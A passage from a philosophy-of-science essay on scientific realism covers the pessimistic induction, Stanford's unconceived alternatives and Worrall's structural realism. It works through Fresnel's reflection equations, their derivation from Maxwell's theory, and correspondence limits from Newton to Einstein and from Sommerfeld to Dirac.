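Wray (2018) objects that earlier generations could have given the same argument. The formula supports his objection, because under steady exponential growth the share of recent work is the same at every date. A physicist in 1900 could have said that most scientific work had been done since 1840, and that Newtonian mechanics and the optical ether had been secure throughout that time. Within a few decades physicists had given up the ether, and Newton's laws had become approximations. Scientific output has kept growing since. According to Baker,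 Powell and colleagues (2025), in *The Scientization of Science*, Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the measurement of scientific output, was wrong to predict in 1963 that growth would level off. If output keeps doubling every 20 years, by 2070 everything published up to 2010 will be an eighth of the total, and our best theories will have passed only the tests in that eighth.

In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach holds that present theories have each had far more predictive success than any theory that scientists later refuted. That may be true, but Newtonian mechanics in 1900 also had far more success than any theory that had failed by then. Fahrbach does establish that Laudan's cases are not representative of science as a whole, which by itself damages the forecast that present theories will fail. His further conclusion, that the best theories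 will stay as they are, assumes that theories stop changing once they have enough evidence, and nobody knows how much evidence that takes.

### Theories nobody had thought of

Roush (2010), in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, argues that pessimists must still show that the unreliability of past scientists is relevant to how reliable we are. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, has proposed such a link, which concerns theorists more than their theories.

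Scientists often support a theory about remote matters by elimination, testing the explanations they can think of and accepting the one that survives. This leads to the truth only if the true explanation is among the candidates. Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives is that the true explanation has repeatedly been missing from the candidates. *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Stanford, 2006) applies this to pangenesis, Darwin's hypothesis that particles from all over the body carry heredity, so that particles from a mother's nose help to form her child's. Francis Galton tested the hypothesis by transfusing blood between rabbits of different varieties and then breeding from them, and found that the transfused blood made no difference to the offspring.

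Stanford is more interested in an explanation Darwin never considered than in Darwin's being wrong. A mother and her child might have similar noses because both noses grew from the same line of hereditary material, with nothing passing from the mother's nose to the child. This explanation fitted the evidence of the time well, and later biologists adopted it.

August Weismann, a German biologist of the next generation, did take that step. He saw that hereditary material must direct the growth of muscle in one place and nerve in another, and concluded that it must break up as an embryo develops, so that each kind of cell receives only the part it needs. He did not consider that nearly every cell might keep the complete set, with different kinds of cell using different parts of it, as biologists now believe.

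Stanford's argument survives the base-rate objection because it bears on the base rate itself. Suppose that in some field scientists think of the true theory only one time in ten. Then however severe their tests, at most one in ten of the theories they end up with will be true. Lewis complained that pessimists say nothing about how rare true theories are among those that scientists propose. Stanford gives a reason to think they are rare, at least where the subject is far from observation, without needing to know how many successful theories later failed. *Pessimistic Inductions* (2022), a set of teaching slides on Wray's classification of these arguments, quotes his claim that present theorists are "no better able to exhaust the space" of serious explanations than past ones were. The fact that theories have improved does not answer this argument, because a theory can fit far more evidence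 than its predecessor and still be only the best that anyone has thought of.

It is still an induction, so the objections about sampling apply to it. Mizrahi thinks Stanford also picked his cases to suit the conclusion, and that a realist could read the same episodes more optimistically. Elay Shech, whose 2019 paper Norton discusses, looked for something common to past and present scientists that would justify carrying the failure forward, but found too much variety in their methods, circumstances and abilities. Sample, in *Stanford’s Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, notes that critics explain the individual failures by the circumstances of the time, and suggests treating the problem as a question about what scientists ought to do. Norton replies that the possibility that we have overlooked something shows that we could be mistaken, but not that we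 are.

Novick and Scholl (2017) reply in *Presume It Not* that biologists have long known how risky it is to accept a cause merely because it would explain the facts. Where they can, biologists look for separate evidence that the cause exists and can produce the effect. Darwin had no such evidence for his particles, and he published pangenesis as a "provisional hypothesis". On this account, Stanford's worry is serious for posits supported only by what they would explain, but much less so for those that scientists can detect and manipulate in several independent ways.

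### Which present claims will last?

Norton, following Stathis Psillos, thinks the worst fault of the pessimistic forecast is that it ignores the present evidence. Chemists have direct and plentiful evidence that burning uses up oxygen, so an earlier generation's mistaken belief in phlogiston is at most a reason to check that evidence with care. Magnus and Callender reach a similar position by a different argument. They want philosophers to stop arguing about "wholesale" realism, which covers all mature science at once, and to ask "retail" questions about particular things such as atoms or neutrinos. Base rates can be estimated for retail questions. For example, physicists looking for the W particle had to know how often other processes would produce similar traces, and they could work that out from independently tested theories about those processes.

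Vickers nevertheless proposes a general test in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). He argues that a claim will last if at least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists regard it as established fact, and if they form a large, international and diverse community. The high threshold excludes some apparent counterexamples. The geologists who denied that continents move, for instance, faced prominent dissenters in Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain. The ether is a harder case, because almost all physicists in the 1880s accepted it. One could answer that they were a small community by modern standards, drawn from a few countries. But then the test, like Fahrbach's argument, relies on the scale of modern science to distinguish present theories from past failures.

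The forecast that present theories will fail is weak as a claim about science in general. Laudan's and Vickers's cases give little reason to expect any particular well-tested theory to fail, and the random samples are too crude to support the opposite prediction. A forecast for a single field can be sound if someone has counted both its failures and its successes. Stanford's cases justify caution about things scientists believe in only because they can't think of a better explanation.

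None of this affects the counterexample argument, which needs only sound cases of successful but false theories, however common true theories are. Saatsi (2005), in *Pessimistic induction and two fallacies*, defends Laudan's side against Lewis and Lange by returning to the argument's original purpose, and concludes that realists still have to attack its premises. Even in the first imaginary world, where 93 per cent of successful theories are true, three false ones succeed. A realist can dismiss these if they succeeded by luck, but luck is a poor explanation of how Fresnel's theory predicted the bright spot. Something in his theory must have been right, and structural realists say it was the equations.

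## What survived when light stopped being a vibration in the ether?

Worrall's 1989 paper rests on a single change of theory, from Augustin Fresnel's account of light as a vibration in the ether to James Clerk Maxwell's account based on the electromagnetic field. Physicists now think Fresnel was wrong about what light is, but textbooks still use his equations for the light a surface reflects, and the same equations follow from Maxwell's theory.

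### The bright spot

In 1818 Fresnel, a French civil engineer, entered a memoir on diffraction, the bending of light round obstacles, for a prize of the Academy of Sciences in Paris. His theory treats every point on an advancing wave as the source of a small secondary wave. To find the brightness at any point, one adds up the secondary waves arriving there, which strengthen one another if they are in step and cancel if they are out of step. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who believed that light consists of particles, worked out that the theory predicts a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small round disc. Every point on the disc's edge is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so the waves from the edge arrive there in step and make it nearly as bright as it would be without the disc. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago, another judge, did the experiment and found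 the bright spot.

The prediction is as novel as a realist could require, but it assumes very little about the ether. It depends on waves that add and cancel, whatever the medium is and whichever way it moves. In 1818 Fresnel still assumed that the ether moves back and forth along the line of travel, as air does in sound. Three years later, in *On the calculation of the hues that polarization develops in crystalline plates*, he argued that it moves only at right angles to the ray, as a rope does when someone shakes one end. He remarked that his diffraction formulas fit the new hypothesis as well as the old one. The mathematics behind the bright spot had therefore survived a change in the account of light a decade before Maxwell was born.

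The spot can also be derived in more than one way. Leconte (2017), in *Predictive success, partial truth and duhemian realism*, compares Poisson's derivation with Fresnel's own and argues that the two derivations are a problem for realists who want to believe only the assumptions that a successful prediction required.

### An ether that resists sliding

Fresnel changed his mind because of polarised light. He and Arago had found that two beams polarised at right angles to each other never interfere, so their combined brightness is always the sum of their separate brightnesses. Vibrations along the ray ought to strengthen or cancel one another whatever the polarisation, but vibrations across the ray cannot cancel when they are at right angles to each other. Brightness depends on the square of the velocity, and by Pythagoras's theorem the square of the combined velocity is the sum of the two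 separate squares, so the brightnesses add.

Sideways waves posed a mechanical difficulty because they need a medium that resists sliding, and nobody thought a fluid could do this. Fresnel imagined the ether's molecules in parallel rows, each molecule resting opposite a gap in the next row. A row that slides a very short way swings back like a pendulum, as it would in a solid. A row that slides further settles into the next set of gaps, so the ether flows. He also supposed that the ether resists compression far more strongly than sliding, which would suppress any vibration along the ray. Thomas Young, who had suggested the comparison with a rope, concluded in 1823 that such an ether would have to be solid, and philosophers now usually call Fresnel's theory an elastic solid theory. The editors of Fresnel's collected works repeat a story that Arago used to say he had not had the courage to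 publish the idea of sideways vibrations.

### Fresnel's four equations

When light in air meets glass, some of it reflects and the rest refracts, entering the glass in a new direction. Let i be the angle between the incoming ray and the perpendicular to the surface, and r the angle between the refracted ray and that perpendicular. Then sin i = n sin r, where n is the refractive index of the glass, the speed of light in air divided by its speed in glass. The plane of incidence is the plane that contains the incoming ray and the perpendicular.

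Any beam can be split into a component that vibrates at right angles to this plane, labelled s, and one that vibrates within it, labelled p. For either component, let I be the amplitude (the greatest size of the vibration) of the incoming wave, R that of the reflected wave and X that of the refracted wave. In their modern form, Fresnel's equations are:

| Component | Reflected wave, R/I | Refracted wave, X/I |
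|---|---|---|
| s (vibrates across the plane of incidence) | −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r) | 2 sin r cos i / sin(i + r) |
| p (vibrates within the plane of incidence) | tan(i − r) / tan(i + r) | 2 sin r cos i / (sin(i + r) cos(i − r)) |

The phrase "polarised in the plane of incidence" has had two opposite meanings. Étienne-Louis Malus, who introduced the term "polarisation" in 1811, defined the plane of polarisation by experiment, before anyone knew which way light vibrates. By his definition, light polarised by reflection from glass is polarised in the plane of incidence. Fresnel kept the definition and concluded that such light vibrates at right angles to that plane. His phrase therefore describes what is now called s-polarised light, which follows the sine formula. Many modern writers use it instead for light whose electric field lies in the plane of incidence, now called p-polarised, which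 follows the tangent formula. A reader who combines Fresnel's wording with a modern book's formula will confuse the two beams.

Suppose light strikes glass of index 1.5 at 45 degrees. Then sin r = 0.7071 / 1.5 = 0.4714, so r is about 28.1 degrees, i − r is 16.9 degrees and i + r is 73.1 degrees. For the s component, the reflected amplitude is −0.290 / 0.957, or −0.303 times the incoming amplitude. Intensity is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects 9.2 per cent of the s light. For the p component, the amplitude ratio is 0.303 / 3.30 = 0.092, so the glass reflects only 0.8 per cent. When the angle of incidence is about 56 degrees, i + r reaches 90 degrees, the tangent in the denominator becomes infinite, and the glass reflects no p light. David Brewster had already found by experiment in 1815 how this angle depends on the index.

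Fresnel tested the formulas on beams that arrived polarised at 45 degrees to the plane of incidence. Such a beam has equal s and p components, so the ratio of their amplitudes after reflection determines the reflected beam's direction of polarisation. The directions he calculated differed by at most a degree and a half from 14 measurements he had made earlier on glass and water.

### The same equations from Maxwell's field

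In the 1860s Maxwell proposed that light is a wave of electric and magnetic fields. The electric field at a point in space is the force that would act on a unit of charge at rest there. It is not the displacement of anything. In 1875 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz published the first derivation of Fresnel's equations from this theory.

The derivation uses two conditions that follow from Maxwell's equations for a non-magnetic insulator such as glass. The part of the electric field that runs along the surface must be the same on both sides of it, and so must the part of the magnetic field that runs along the surface. In the s component the whole electric field runs along the surface, so

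I + R = X.

The magnetic field in each wave is proportional to the electric field times the refractive index. Only a fraction of it runs along the surface, cos i in air and cos r in glass, and the reflected wave counts negatively because it travels away from the surface. So

(I − R) cos i = n X cos r.

Eliminating X gives R/I = (cos i − n cos r) / (cos i + n cos r). Since n = sin i / sin r, this equals −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r), which is Fresnel's formula.

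Fresnel had reached it in 1821 by treating reflection as a collision, in which a thin slice of ether in the air strikes a heavier slice in the glass and rebounds. In January 1823 he presented a different derivation, which *Fresnel's Formula* sets out. He assumed that the ether's movement along the surface is the same on both sides, which again gives I + R = X. He also assumed that the reflected and refracted waves together carry as much energy as the incoming one. In his theory the ether is denser in glass, by a factor of n², so a vibration of a given size carries n times as much energy per second through glass as through air. Allowing for the different widths of the beams, conservation of energy requires that

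(I² − R²) cos i = n X² cos r.

But I² − R² is (I + R)(I − R), and I + R equals X, so dividing both sides by X leaves (I − R) cos i = nX cos r, which is Maxwell's condition on the magnetic field. Fresnel and Maxwell were therefore solving the same pair of equations. The same is true for the p component, where both theories give (I − R) cos i = X cos r and I + R = nX.

The p component also shows what was wrong with the ether. A p wave vibrates partly along the surface and partly at right angles to it, and Fresnel imposed no condition on the part at right angles. His formulas make this part n² times as large just outside the glass as just inside, or 2.25 times for a refractive index of 1.5. If two touching pieces of a solid moved like that, gaps would open between them or they would overlap. *Fresnel's Formula* points out that his "displacement" therefore could not have been a displacement in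 any ordinary elastic solid. An electric field must jump by exactly this factor at the surface of the glass, so Fresnel's equations were right about light even though they were inconsistent with the medium he had in mind.

### What Poincaré and Worrall concluded

Poincaré used Fresnel's theory of light as his example when he wrote that the true reality lies in what remains of old theories. In *Science and Hypothesis*, he argued that Fresnel's equations are still true because they express real relations. Fresnel spoke of a motion where later physicists spoke of an electric current, but Poincaré held that both words name pictures we put in place of things we cannot know. He thought we can know only the relations between those things.

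Worrall adopted this conclusion and credited Poincaré. He argued that Fresnel was completely wrong about what oscillates but right about how it oscillates. Optical effects depend on something that vibrates at right angles to the ray and obeys Fresnel's equations, though it turned out to be a field instead of the particles of a medium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Worrall as saying that the continuity was "one of form or structure, not of content". Worrall did not adopt the rest of Poincaré's philosophy, which included Kantian views about arithmetic and the view that the geometry of space is a matter of convention.

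Poincaré had said that Fresnel aimed to predict optical phenomena, not to find out whether there is an ether or whether it consists of atoms. Worrall corrected this history, replying that Fresnel did want to know what the ether is like. Fresnel's 1821 paper mostly supports Worrall, since it works out how the ether's molecules are arranged in rows, which Fresnel would hardly have done if he had no interest in the ether's constitution. But Poincaré was not entirely wrong, because Fresnel allowed in a footnote to his collision argument that things might not happen exactly this way, and that the mechanical model might still represent most optical properties accurately enough.

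Worrall meant this position to answer both main arguments about realism. According to the no-miracles argument, Fresnel's success needs an explanation. Worrall's is that the theory had the right structure, which is a stronger claim than that its predictions came true. Worrall can also accept every step of Laudan's counterexample argument. On his view, the ether theory succeeded because its structure was correct, and he claims no more than correct structure for present theories. If physicists one day give up the electromagnetic field, a structural realist will expect the equations to survive. Worrall also doesn't need to argue, as some realists do, that "ether" referred to the field all along.

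Worrall admitted that the case is unusual. Fresnel's equations passed into Maxwell's theory unchanged, whereas old equations more often survive only as limiting cases of new ones. A structural realist who relied on this case alone would be generalising from the most favourable example.

Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, finds the case even less tidy than this admission suggests, because neither Maxwell nor his followers gave up the ether before Einstein's papers of 1905. They regarded a field as a state of the ether. Wright says philosophers since the 1980s have badly distorted this history by often describing Maxwell, or at least his followers, as replacing the ether with a field that exists in its own right. The change that Worrall's argument needs therefore took about eighty years and ended with Einstein. This does the argument little harm, since Fresnel's equations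 survived Einstein as well.

Wright's other, more serious complaint is that Fresnel's equations hold only under certain conditions, and a realist who relies on them has to say so. For example, they assume that the response of the glass is proportional to the field of the light. This fails in a powerful laser beam, where some crystals send back part of the light at twice its original frequency, which the four equations have no term for. The equations survived unchanged, but physicists now know they apply only within a limited range, which Fresnel did not know.

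### Did the equations do the work alone?

Laudan had said that only a closet positivist would be content with the equations, and in this case he has a point. Fresnel's four equations relate the angles of light beams to their brightness, and anyone can measure both. A constructive empiricist like van Fraassen can believe the equations without believing in ether or fields. Nobody doubted that new theories keep the old experimental laws. Worrall said that much more than these laws had carried over from Fresnel to Maxwell, so he has to say what else did.

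Newman (2006), in *Beyond structural realism*, argues that he cannot do so without giving up his position. Belief in the retained equations either collapses into empiricism, or grows into full scientific realism, or becomes so abstract that it is trivial. (The last possibility resembles an older objection by a different Newman, the mathematician Max Newman, that purely structural knowledge tells us little more than how many things there are.)

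The best candidates for the rest are the assumptions that Fresnel's derivation shares with Maxwell's. In both theories, light vibrates at right angles to the ray, separate vibrations add together, the component of the vibration parallel to the surface is the same on both sides, and energy is conserved there. None of these assumptions is an observation. The molecules, their rows and the density of the ether have no counterpart in the modern theory.

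The history suggests that these shared assumptions helped Fresnel get the right results. Young and Poisson had already correctly calculated how much light glass reflects at perpendicular incidence (4 per cent for an index of 1.5), using an ether that vibrates along the ray, as air does in sound. A beam that arrives head-on has no plane of incidence, so the direction of vibration doesn't affect the amount reflected. When the beam arrives at a slant, s and p light reflect differently, and vibrations along the ray cannot explain why. Fresnel also noted that the minus sign in his sine formula stands for a half-cycle shift he had seen in experiments. The shift had been a difficulty for him while he thought that light vibrates along the ray.

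The mechanical explanation was much easier to replace. Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, observed that Fresnel derived the sine formula from the laws of colliding bodies but had to add a hypothesis to get the tangent formula. Within two years, Fresnel replaced the collisions with conservation of energy, and neither formula changed.

Other physicists derived the same reflection laws from an ether incompatible with Fresnel's. In the 1830s James MacCullagh in Dublin and Franz Neumann in Königsberg supposed that the ether is equally dense everywhere but less stiff in glass. To match the observations, they had to assume that light vibrates within Malus's plane of polarisation, not at right angles to it as Fresnel believed. George Gabriel Stokes tested the question in 1849 by passing polarised light through a fine grating, and the result favoured Fresnel. On Maxwell's theory both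 sides had described something real, since Fresnel's vibrations match the electric field and MacCullagh's match the magnetic field, which is at right angles to it. So Fresnel's four equations do not settle even the direction of the vibration without further experiments and a theory of how light acts on matter.

MacCullagh is a better example for structural realists than Fresnel in one respect. According to Darrigol's *James MacCullagh's ether* (2010), MacCullagh gave up mechanical models for a more abstract method, and thereby found the structure that optics later shared with Maxwell's theory. He also found the correct conditions at the surface, although Almeida concludes that MacCullagh's work does not seem to have contributed to the development of electromagnetic theory.

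In one case, Fresnel's equations gave a correct result that no picture of the ether had supplied. When light inside glass meets the surface at a large enough angle, all of it is reflected. No refracted ray exists, so there is no angle r, and the formulas for R/I give numbers that contain the square root of −1. These numbers have a magnitude of exactly 1, which fits the fact that all the light comes back. Fresnel guessed that their imaginary part stands for a shift in the timing of the wave, an interpretation that Whewell quotes him as finding "most natural and most probable". For glass of index 1.5, the formulas imply that a reflection at about 53 degrees shifts the p and s components by an eighth of a cycle relative to each other. Two such reflections should therefore turn a suitably polarised beam into one whose vibration goes round in a circle. Fresnel's experiments of this kind confirmed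 the formulas. He already knew that total reflection shifts the two components by different amounts, but he got the size of the shift from the algebra.

Whether this supports structural realism depends on how much counts as structure. As an alternative to structural realism, Saatsi (2005) proposes that Fresnel succeeded because he identified properties that very different things can share, as a stretched spring and a charged battery both store energy. One such property would be having a component parallel to a surface that is the same on both sides of it. The electric field has this property, and Fresnel's ether was supposed to have it. Busch (2008), in *Eclectic realism*, objects that such a property has no effects apart from those of the particular thing that has it, so it is unclear what the property could explain. That would be a serious problem for explaining why glass reflects light,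 but it is a smaller one for explaining why Fresnel's calculation worked, because there it is enough that the electric field behaves as he thought the ether did in the respects he used.

Saatsi and Worrall nearly agree on this case. Both hold that something vibrates across the ray and carries energy, and neither trusts Fresnel about what it is. An ordinary realist will call this claim a partial truth about the nature of light, while Worrall will call it a truth about structure. Newman is right that the position has moved some way towards full realism, though it is still well short of belief in the ether.

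Stemeroff (2022) accepts that the survival of structure helps a realist only if it shows that both theories represent the same reality, and cites a remark by Psillos that it could otherwise be merely "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Convenience is a poor explanation of why Fresnel's equations survived, although an antirealist might say that physicists keep old equations for that reason. Maxwell built his theory on experiments with charges, currents and magnets, and Lorentz did not have to add Fresnel's equations to it, because they followed from conditions the theory already imposed on the field at any surface.

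## Does mathematical structure survive other changes of theory?

Few equations pass into a new theory unchanged as Fresnel's did, so Worrall's general claim about structure rests mostly on old equations that return as limiting cases of new ones. Physicists call the requirement that new theories recover old ones in this way the correspondence principle. Bohr introduced the name for his rule that quantum calculations must approach classical ones when the quantum numbers are large. In 1971 the philosopher Heinz Post extended the rule to all theories, holding that an acceptable new theory must reduce to its predecessor under the conditions in which tests had confirmed the predecessor.

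Worrall emphasised that the correspondence principle applies only to the mathematics. Einstein's equations approach Newton's, but he could see no sense in which a force acting across empty space approximates a curvature of space and time. He therefore took the principle as evidence for structural realism but not for full scientific realism.

### From Newton to Einstein

In special relativity, momentum is Newton's mv divided by √(1 − v²/c²). At low speeds, this is nearly mv multiplied by 1 + v²/2c². The Earth travels round the Sun at 30 km/s, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so v²/c² is one part in 100 million. The correction to its momentum is half that, or 5 parts in a billion.

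In *Two Dogmas of Structural Realism*, Rivadulla (2010) denies that any structure survives the change from Newtonian mechanics to relativity. Newton's kinetic energy is ½mv², whereas the relativistic one is mc²/√(1 − v²/c²) − mc², and he sees no similarity between the two formulas. But the second formula equals ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …, where the remaining terms are smaller still at low speeds. At the Earth's orbital speed, the second term is less than a hundred-millionth of the first. So although the formulas look different, at low speeds they describe almost the same relation between speed and energy, which is what a structural realist cares about. Rivadulla also objects that physicists often reach the limit by letting the speed of light go to infinity, which relativity forbids. They do, but they don't need to, since the calculation for the Earth keeps the speed of light fixed.

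Rivadulla's more interesting objection concerns gravity. General relativity has no gravitational force. Matter curves space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest path available. For a slow body in a weak field, the theory gives an acceleration of (c²/2) dg₀₀/dx, where g₀₀ is the part of the geometry that determines how fast clocks run at each place. Newton's theory gives −dφ/dx, where φ is the gravitational potential. Rivadulla says that physicists recover Newton's law only by setting these expressions equal, and that doing so contaminates the new theory with the old one.

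He is partly right. Einstein used Newton's theory to guide his search for the field equations and to fix the constant in them that sets the strength of gravity. But writing φ for −c²g₀₀/2, apart from a constant, only names a quantity general relativity already contains. For weak fields and slow matter, the field equations then imply that ∇²φ = 4πGρ, where G is Newton's constant and ρ is the density of matter. This is the inverse-square law in another form, so the equation carries over even though the idea of a force does not.

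Newton's equations also fail as a good approximation should, with only a tiny error in Mercury's orbit. The point of the orbit nearest the Sun slowly moves round, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers still could not explain about 43 arcseconds of this motion per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity adds about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or about 8 parts in 100 million of a full turn. Over the 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century, this adds up to 43 arcseconds.

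Some of Newton's explanations survive along with his equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. Newton explained this by the Earth's uneven pull on the Moon, and physicists still accept his explanation, including what it implies about how the Moon would behave under different conditions. Some structural realists count such facts about how one thing depends on another as part of the structure that science discovers.

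A new theory may also contain equations that the old one lacked. The philosopher Hans Radder points out that nothing in Newtonian mechanics corresponds to E = mc², the equation for the energy of a body at rest. Votsis (2011), in *Structural Realism: Continuity and Its Limits*, answers that the correspondence principle requires only that successful old structures have counterparts in the new theory, so new structures need not have counterparts in the old one.

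### A restatement that Newton never made

The calculation with g₀₀ shows that Einstein's equations approach Newton's in a particular situation. Physicists who work out precisely what Einstein's whole theory approaches get a slightly different theory, one that the mathematician Élie Cartan developed in the 1920s.

General relativity has a single metric, a mathematical object that determines both times and distances. In the Newtonian limit, the metric splits in two. One part measures the time between events, on which all observers agree, and the other measures distances between simultaneous events. Gravity is still curvature, as in Einstein's theory, and a falling apple still follows the straightest available path. In Newton's *Principia*, by contrast, a force pulls the apple away from the path it would otherwise take. But the limiting theory, now called Newton–Cartan theory, gives the same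 orbits as Newton's.

The theory recovered in the limit is one that Newton never stated, which is awkward for a structural realist. Mathematicians devised it after general relativity, in part to make the comparison possible. The limit also depends on what one wants to preserve. Samuel Fletcher showed in 2019 that making it rigorous involves choosing which measurable quantities the two theories should nearly agree on.

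The best reply starts from Newton's observation in the *Principia* that if all the bodies in a system were accelerated equally and in the same direction, they would go on moving relative to one another exactly as before. No observation of their relative motions could therefore reveal a uniform gravitational field that filled the whole universe. Newton's formulation treats a universe with such a field as different from one without it, while Cartan's does not. So one can say that general relativity preserves the part of Newton's structure that affected what anyone could observe, and drops a surplus. Philosophers of physics still disagree about whether the two formulations are one theory. Even if they are, physicists used the theory that replaced Newton's to separate the surplus from the rest.

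### Limits that jump

Some limits are less smooth than the one in the momentum formula. Votsis takes a definition of singular limits from the philosopher of physics Michael Redhead. For a family of structures that depend on a number p, the limit as p goes to zero is singular if the structures are all of one kind whenever p differs from zero but of a different kind when p is zero.

Relativity provides an example, with 1/c² as p. Suppose two explosions 300,000 km apart are simultaneous for an observer at rest relative to the Sun. For someone moving at 30 km/s along the line between them, they happen a ten-thousandth of a second apart. If light were faster, the gap would be smaller, but as long as the speed of light is finite, observers in relative motion can disagree about which events are simultaneous. As 1/c² approaches zero, relativity's numerical predictions smoothly approach Newton's,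 but absolute simultaneity, a central feature of his theory, appears only when 1/c² is exactly zero.

The classical limit of quantum mechanics is discontinuous in a different way. According to classical mechanics, a particle bouncing back and forth in a narrow box spends equal time in every part of it, so the chance of finding it in the left-hand quarter is 25 per cent. In quantum mechanics the chance is 9 per cent in the state of lowest energy and 24.8 per cent in the 101st state, and Bohr's principle requires this agreement at high energies. But the 101st state also has 100 points inside the box where the probability of finding the particle is zero, and the number of such points grows with the energy. The quantum pattern therefore never flattens into the classical one, but becomes so fine that only its average matters.

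Robert Batterman argued in *The Devil in the Details* (2002) that the region near a singular limit between two theories often needs explanations that neither theory provides on its own. In one of his examples, the rainbow, raindrops concentrate light near a particular angle. Ray optics predicts infinite brightness there, while wave optics predicts a finite peak with fringes beside it, which are sometimes visible as faint extra bows. If the wavelength were a thousand times shorter, the peak would be only about ten times brighter, and the fringes would still be there but a hundred times narrower. Physicists describe the fringes as decorating a pattern of rays, although there are no rays in the wave theory. Gordon Belot replied in 2005 that the fringes follow from the wave equation and that rays are a convenient way of organising the calculation. On either account, ray optics correctly predicts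 where the bright curves lie, so the dispute hardly matters for the survival of structure.

Votsis replies to the general problem by distinguishing degrees of discontinuity. A circle squashed into an oval no longer has a point equidistant from its whole edge, but it still encloses an area. A circle turned into a straight line loses both features. Votsis counts a structure as preserved if at least some of its essential features survive. He argues that such survival is unlikely to be an accident, because two structures drawn at random would almost never share essential features.

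This argument does not account for how physicists build theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the energy functions of quantum mechanics are often modeled on classical ones, with operators replacing the ordinary variables for position and momentum. A structure copied from another is bound to share features with it, so the survival of classical structure in quantum mechanics is weaker evidence than the survival of Fresnel's equations, which Lorentz derived from conditions Maxwell's theory already imposed. It is still some evidence, because theories built this way predicted a great deal that classical physics could not, and Putnam argued that the policy of preserving old laws would hardly work so well if those laws were not roughly true.

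Rivadulla thinks one quantum case refutes the idea of retained structure. Planck's law of 1900 describes the radiation inside a hot oven. As Planck's constant h goes to zero, the law turns into the classical Rayleigh–Jeans law, which implies that the oven contains infinite energy. Rivadulla argues that if Planck's law contained the classical law, it would have to be wrong too. But the correspondence principle requires agreement only where the old law had passed its tests. At room temperature, Planck's law nearly matches the classical law at low frequencies, differing by half a per cent for microwaves of about 60 gigahertz. At a frequency a thousand times higher, in the infrared, it corrects a classical value that is about 2,200 times too large. The infinite total comes entirely from high frequencies.

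### A formula that survived without its theory

Atomic physics shows that an equation can survive a change of theory even when the old theory had the structure of its subject wrong, although its survival is usually taken to show that the theory had that structure right.

In Bohr's model of 1913, the energy of the electron in a hydrogen atom is −13.6/n² electronvolts, where n is a positive whole number. Schrödinger's wave mechanics gives the same formula. Rivadulla expects structural realists to count this as retained structure, but prefers to say that the new theory explains part of the old one. Although the energies stayed the same, their relation to the electron's angular momentum changed. In the lowest state, Bohr's electron circles the nucleus with angular momentum ħ, whereas Schrödinger's has none.

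Arnold Sommerfeld's extension of the model is more puzzling. In 1916 he allowed the orbits to be ellipses and applied special relativity to the electron. An elliptical orbit then slowly turns, as Mercury's does, and its energy depends slightly on its shape. Sommerfeld's formula for the electron's total energy is

E = mc² / √(1 + α² / (s + √(k² − α²))²).

Here α is a constant close to 1/137, k is the angular momentum in units of ħ (1, 2, 3 and so on), s describes the electron's in-and-out motion (0, 1, 2 and so on), and s + k is Bohr's n. When n is 2, the ellipse and the circle differ in energy by 13 millionths of the electron's binding energy. This difference splits the lines of the hydrogen spectrum very finely. In ionised helium the splitting is 16 times as large, and Friedrich Paschen's 1916 measurements of it agreed with the formula.

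Twelve years later, Dirac's equation for the electron gave exactly the same energies. But Dirac's theory has no orbits, and k no longer stands for the angular momentum of an orbit. It is the electron's total angular momentum plus a half, and that total includes spin, which physicists first proposed in 1925. Sommerfeld's formula was right because two mistakes cancelled. He had the wrong motion, and he left out spin. Correcting only the motion, by using a relativistic wave equation without spin, makes the splitting for n = 2 too large by a factor of 8/3. Schrödinger found this disagreement in 1925 and set the equation aside.

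A structural realist could say that the structure is the pattern of energies, which Sommerfeld had right. That claim is true, but it is close to a claim about the positions of spectral lines, which an empiricist can accept. If the structure includes what the numbers s and k describe, Sommerfeld had it wrong. His theory does share some deeper relations with Dirac's, such as the relativistic link between energy and momentum and the inverse-square attraction of the nucleus. These help explain why he came close, but not why he was exactly right. The physicist Lawrence Biedenharn argued in 1983 that the agreement comes from a symmetry common to the two problems. If so, the theories did share a structure that explains the agreement, though Sommerfeld did not know about it.

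Stemeroff argues in *Structural Realism and the Interpretation of Mathematical Structure* that an equation describes something only together with an account of what its symbols stand for, and that this account may change. Comparing the derivations as well as the results is a sensible check. The conditions from which Fresnel derived his equations in 1823 reappear in Maxwell's theory as conditions on the electric and magnetic fields, but Sommerfeld's orbits are absent from Dirac's theory.

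The formula was not exactly right either. It gives the same energy to two different states of hydrogen with n = 2, but in 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford found that the energies differ by about a tenth of the splitting that Sommerfeld had calculated.

### Phlogiston without equations

Eighteenth-century chemistry had few equations to preserve. According to the phlogiston theory, a metal heated in air gives off phlogiston, as a burning body does, and leaves a powder called a calx. In the 1780s, Antoine Lavoisier argued instead that the metal combines with oxygen from the air. Modern chemists accept a broader version of his theory, in which the substance that burns fully or partly transfers electrons to another substance, which need not be oxygen.

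| Process | Phlogiston theory | Modern chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal burns | Charcoal gives off phlogiston | Carbon partly gives up electrons to oxygen |
| A metal becomes a calx | The metal gives off phlogiston | The metal gives up electrons to oxygen |
| A metal dissolves in acid | Phlogiston escapes as an inflammable gas | The metal gives electrons to hydrogen ions, and hydrogen escapes |
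| Charcoal turns a calx into metal | Phlogiston passes from the charcoal to the calx | Carbon takes the oxygen, and the metal regains its electrons |

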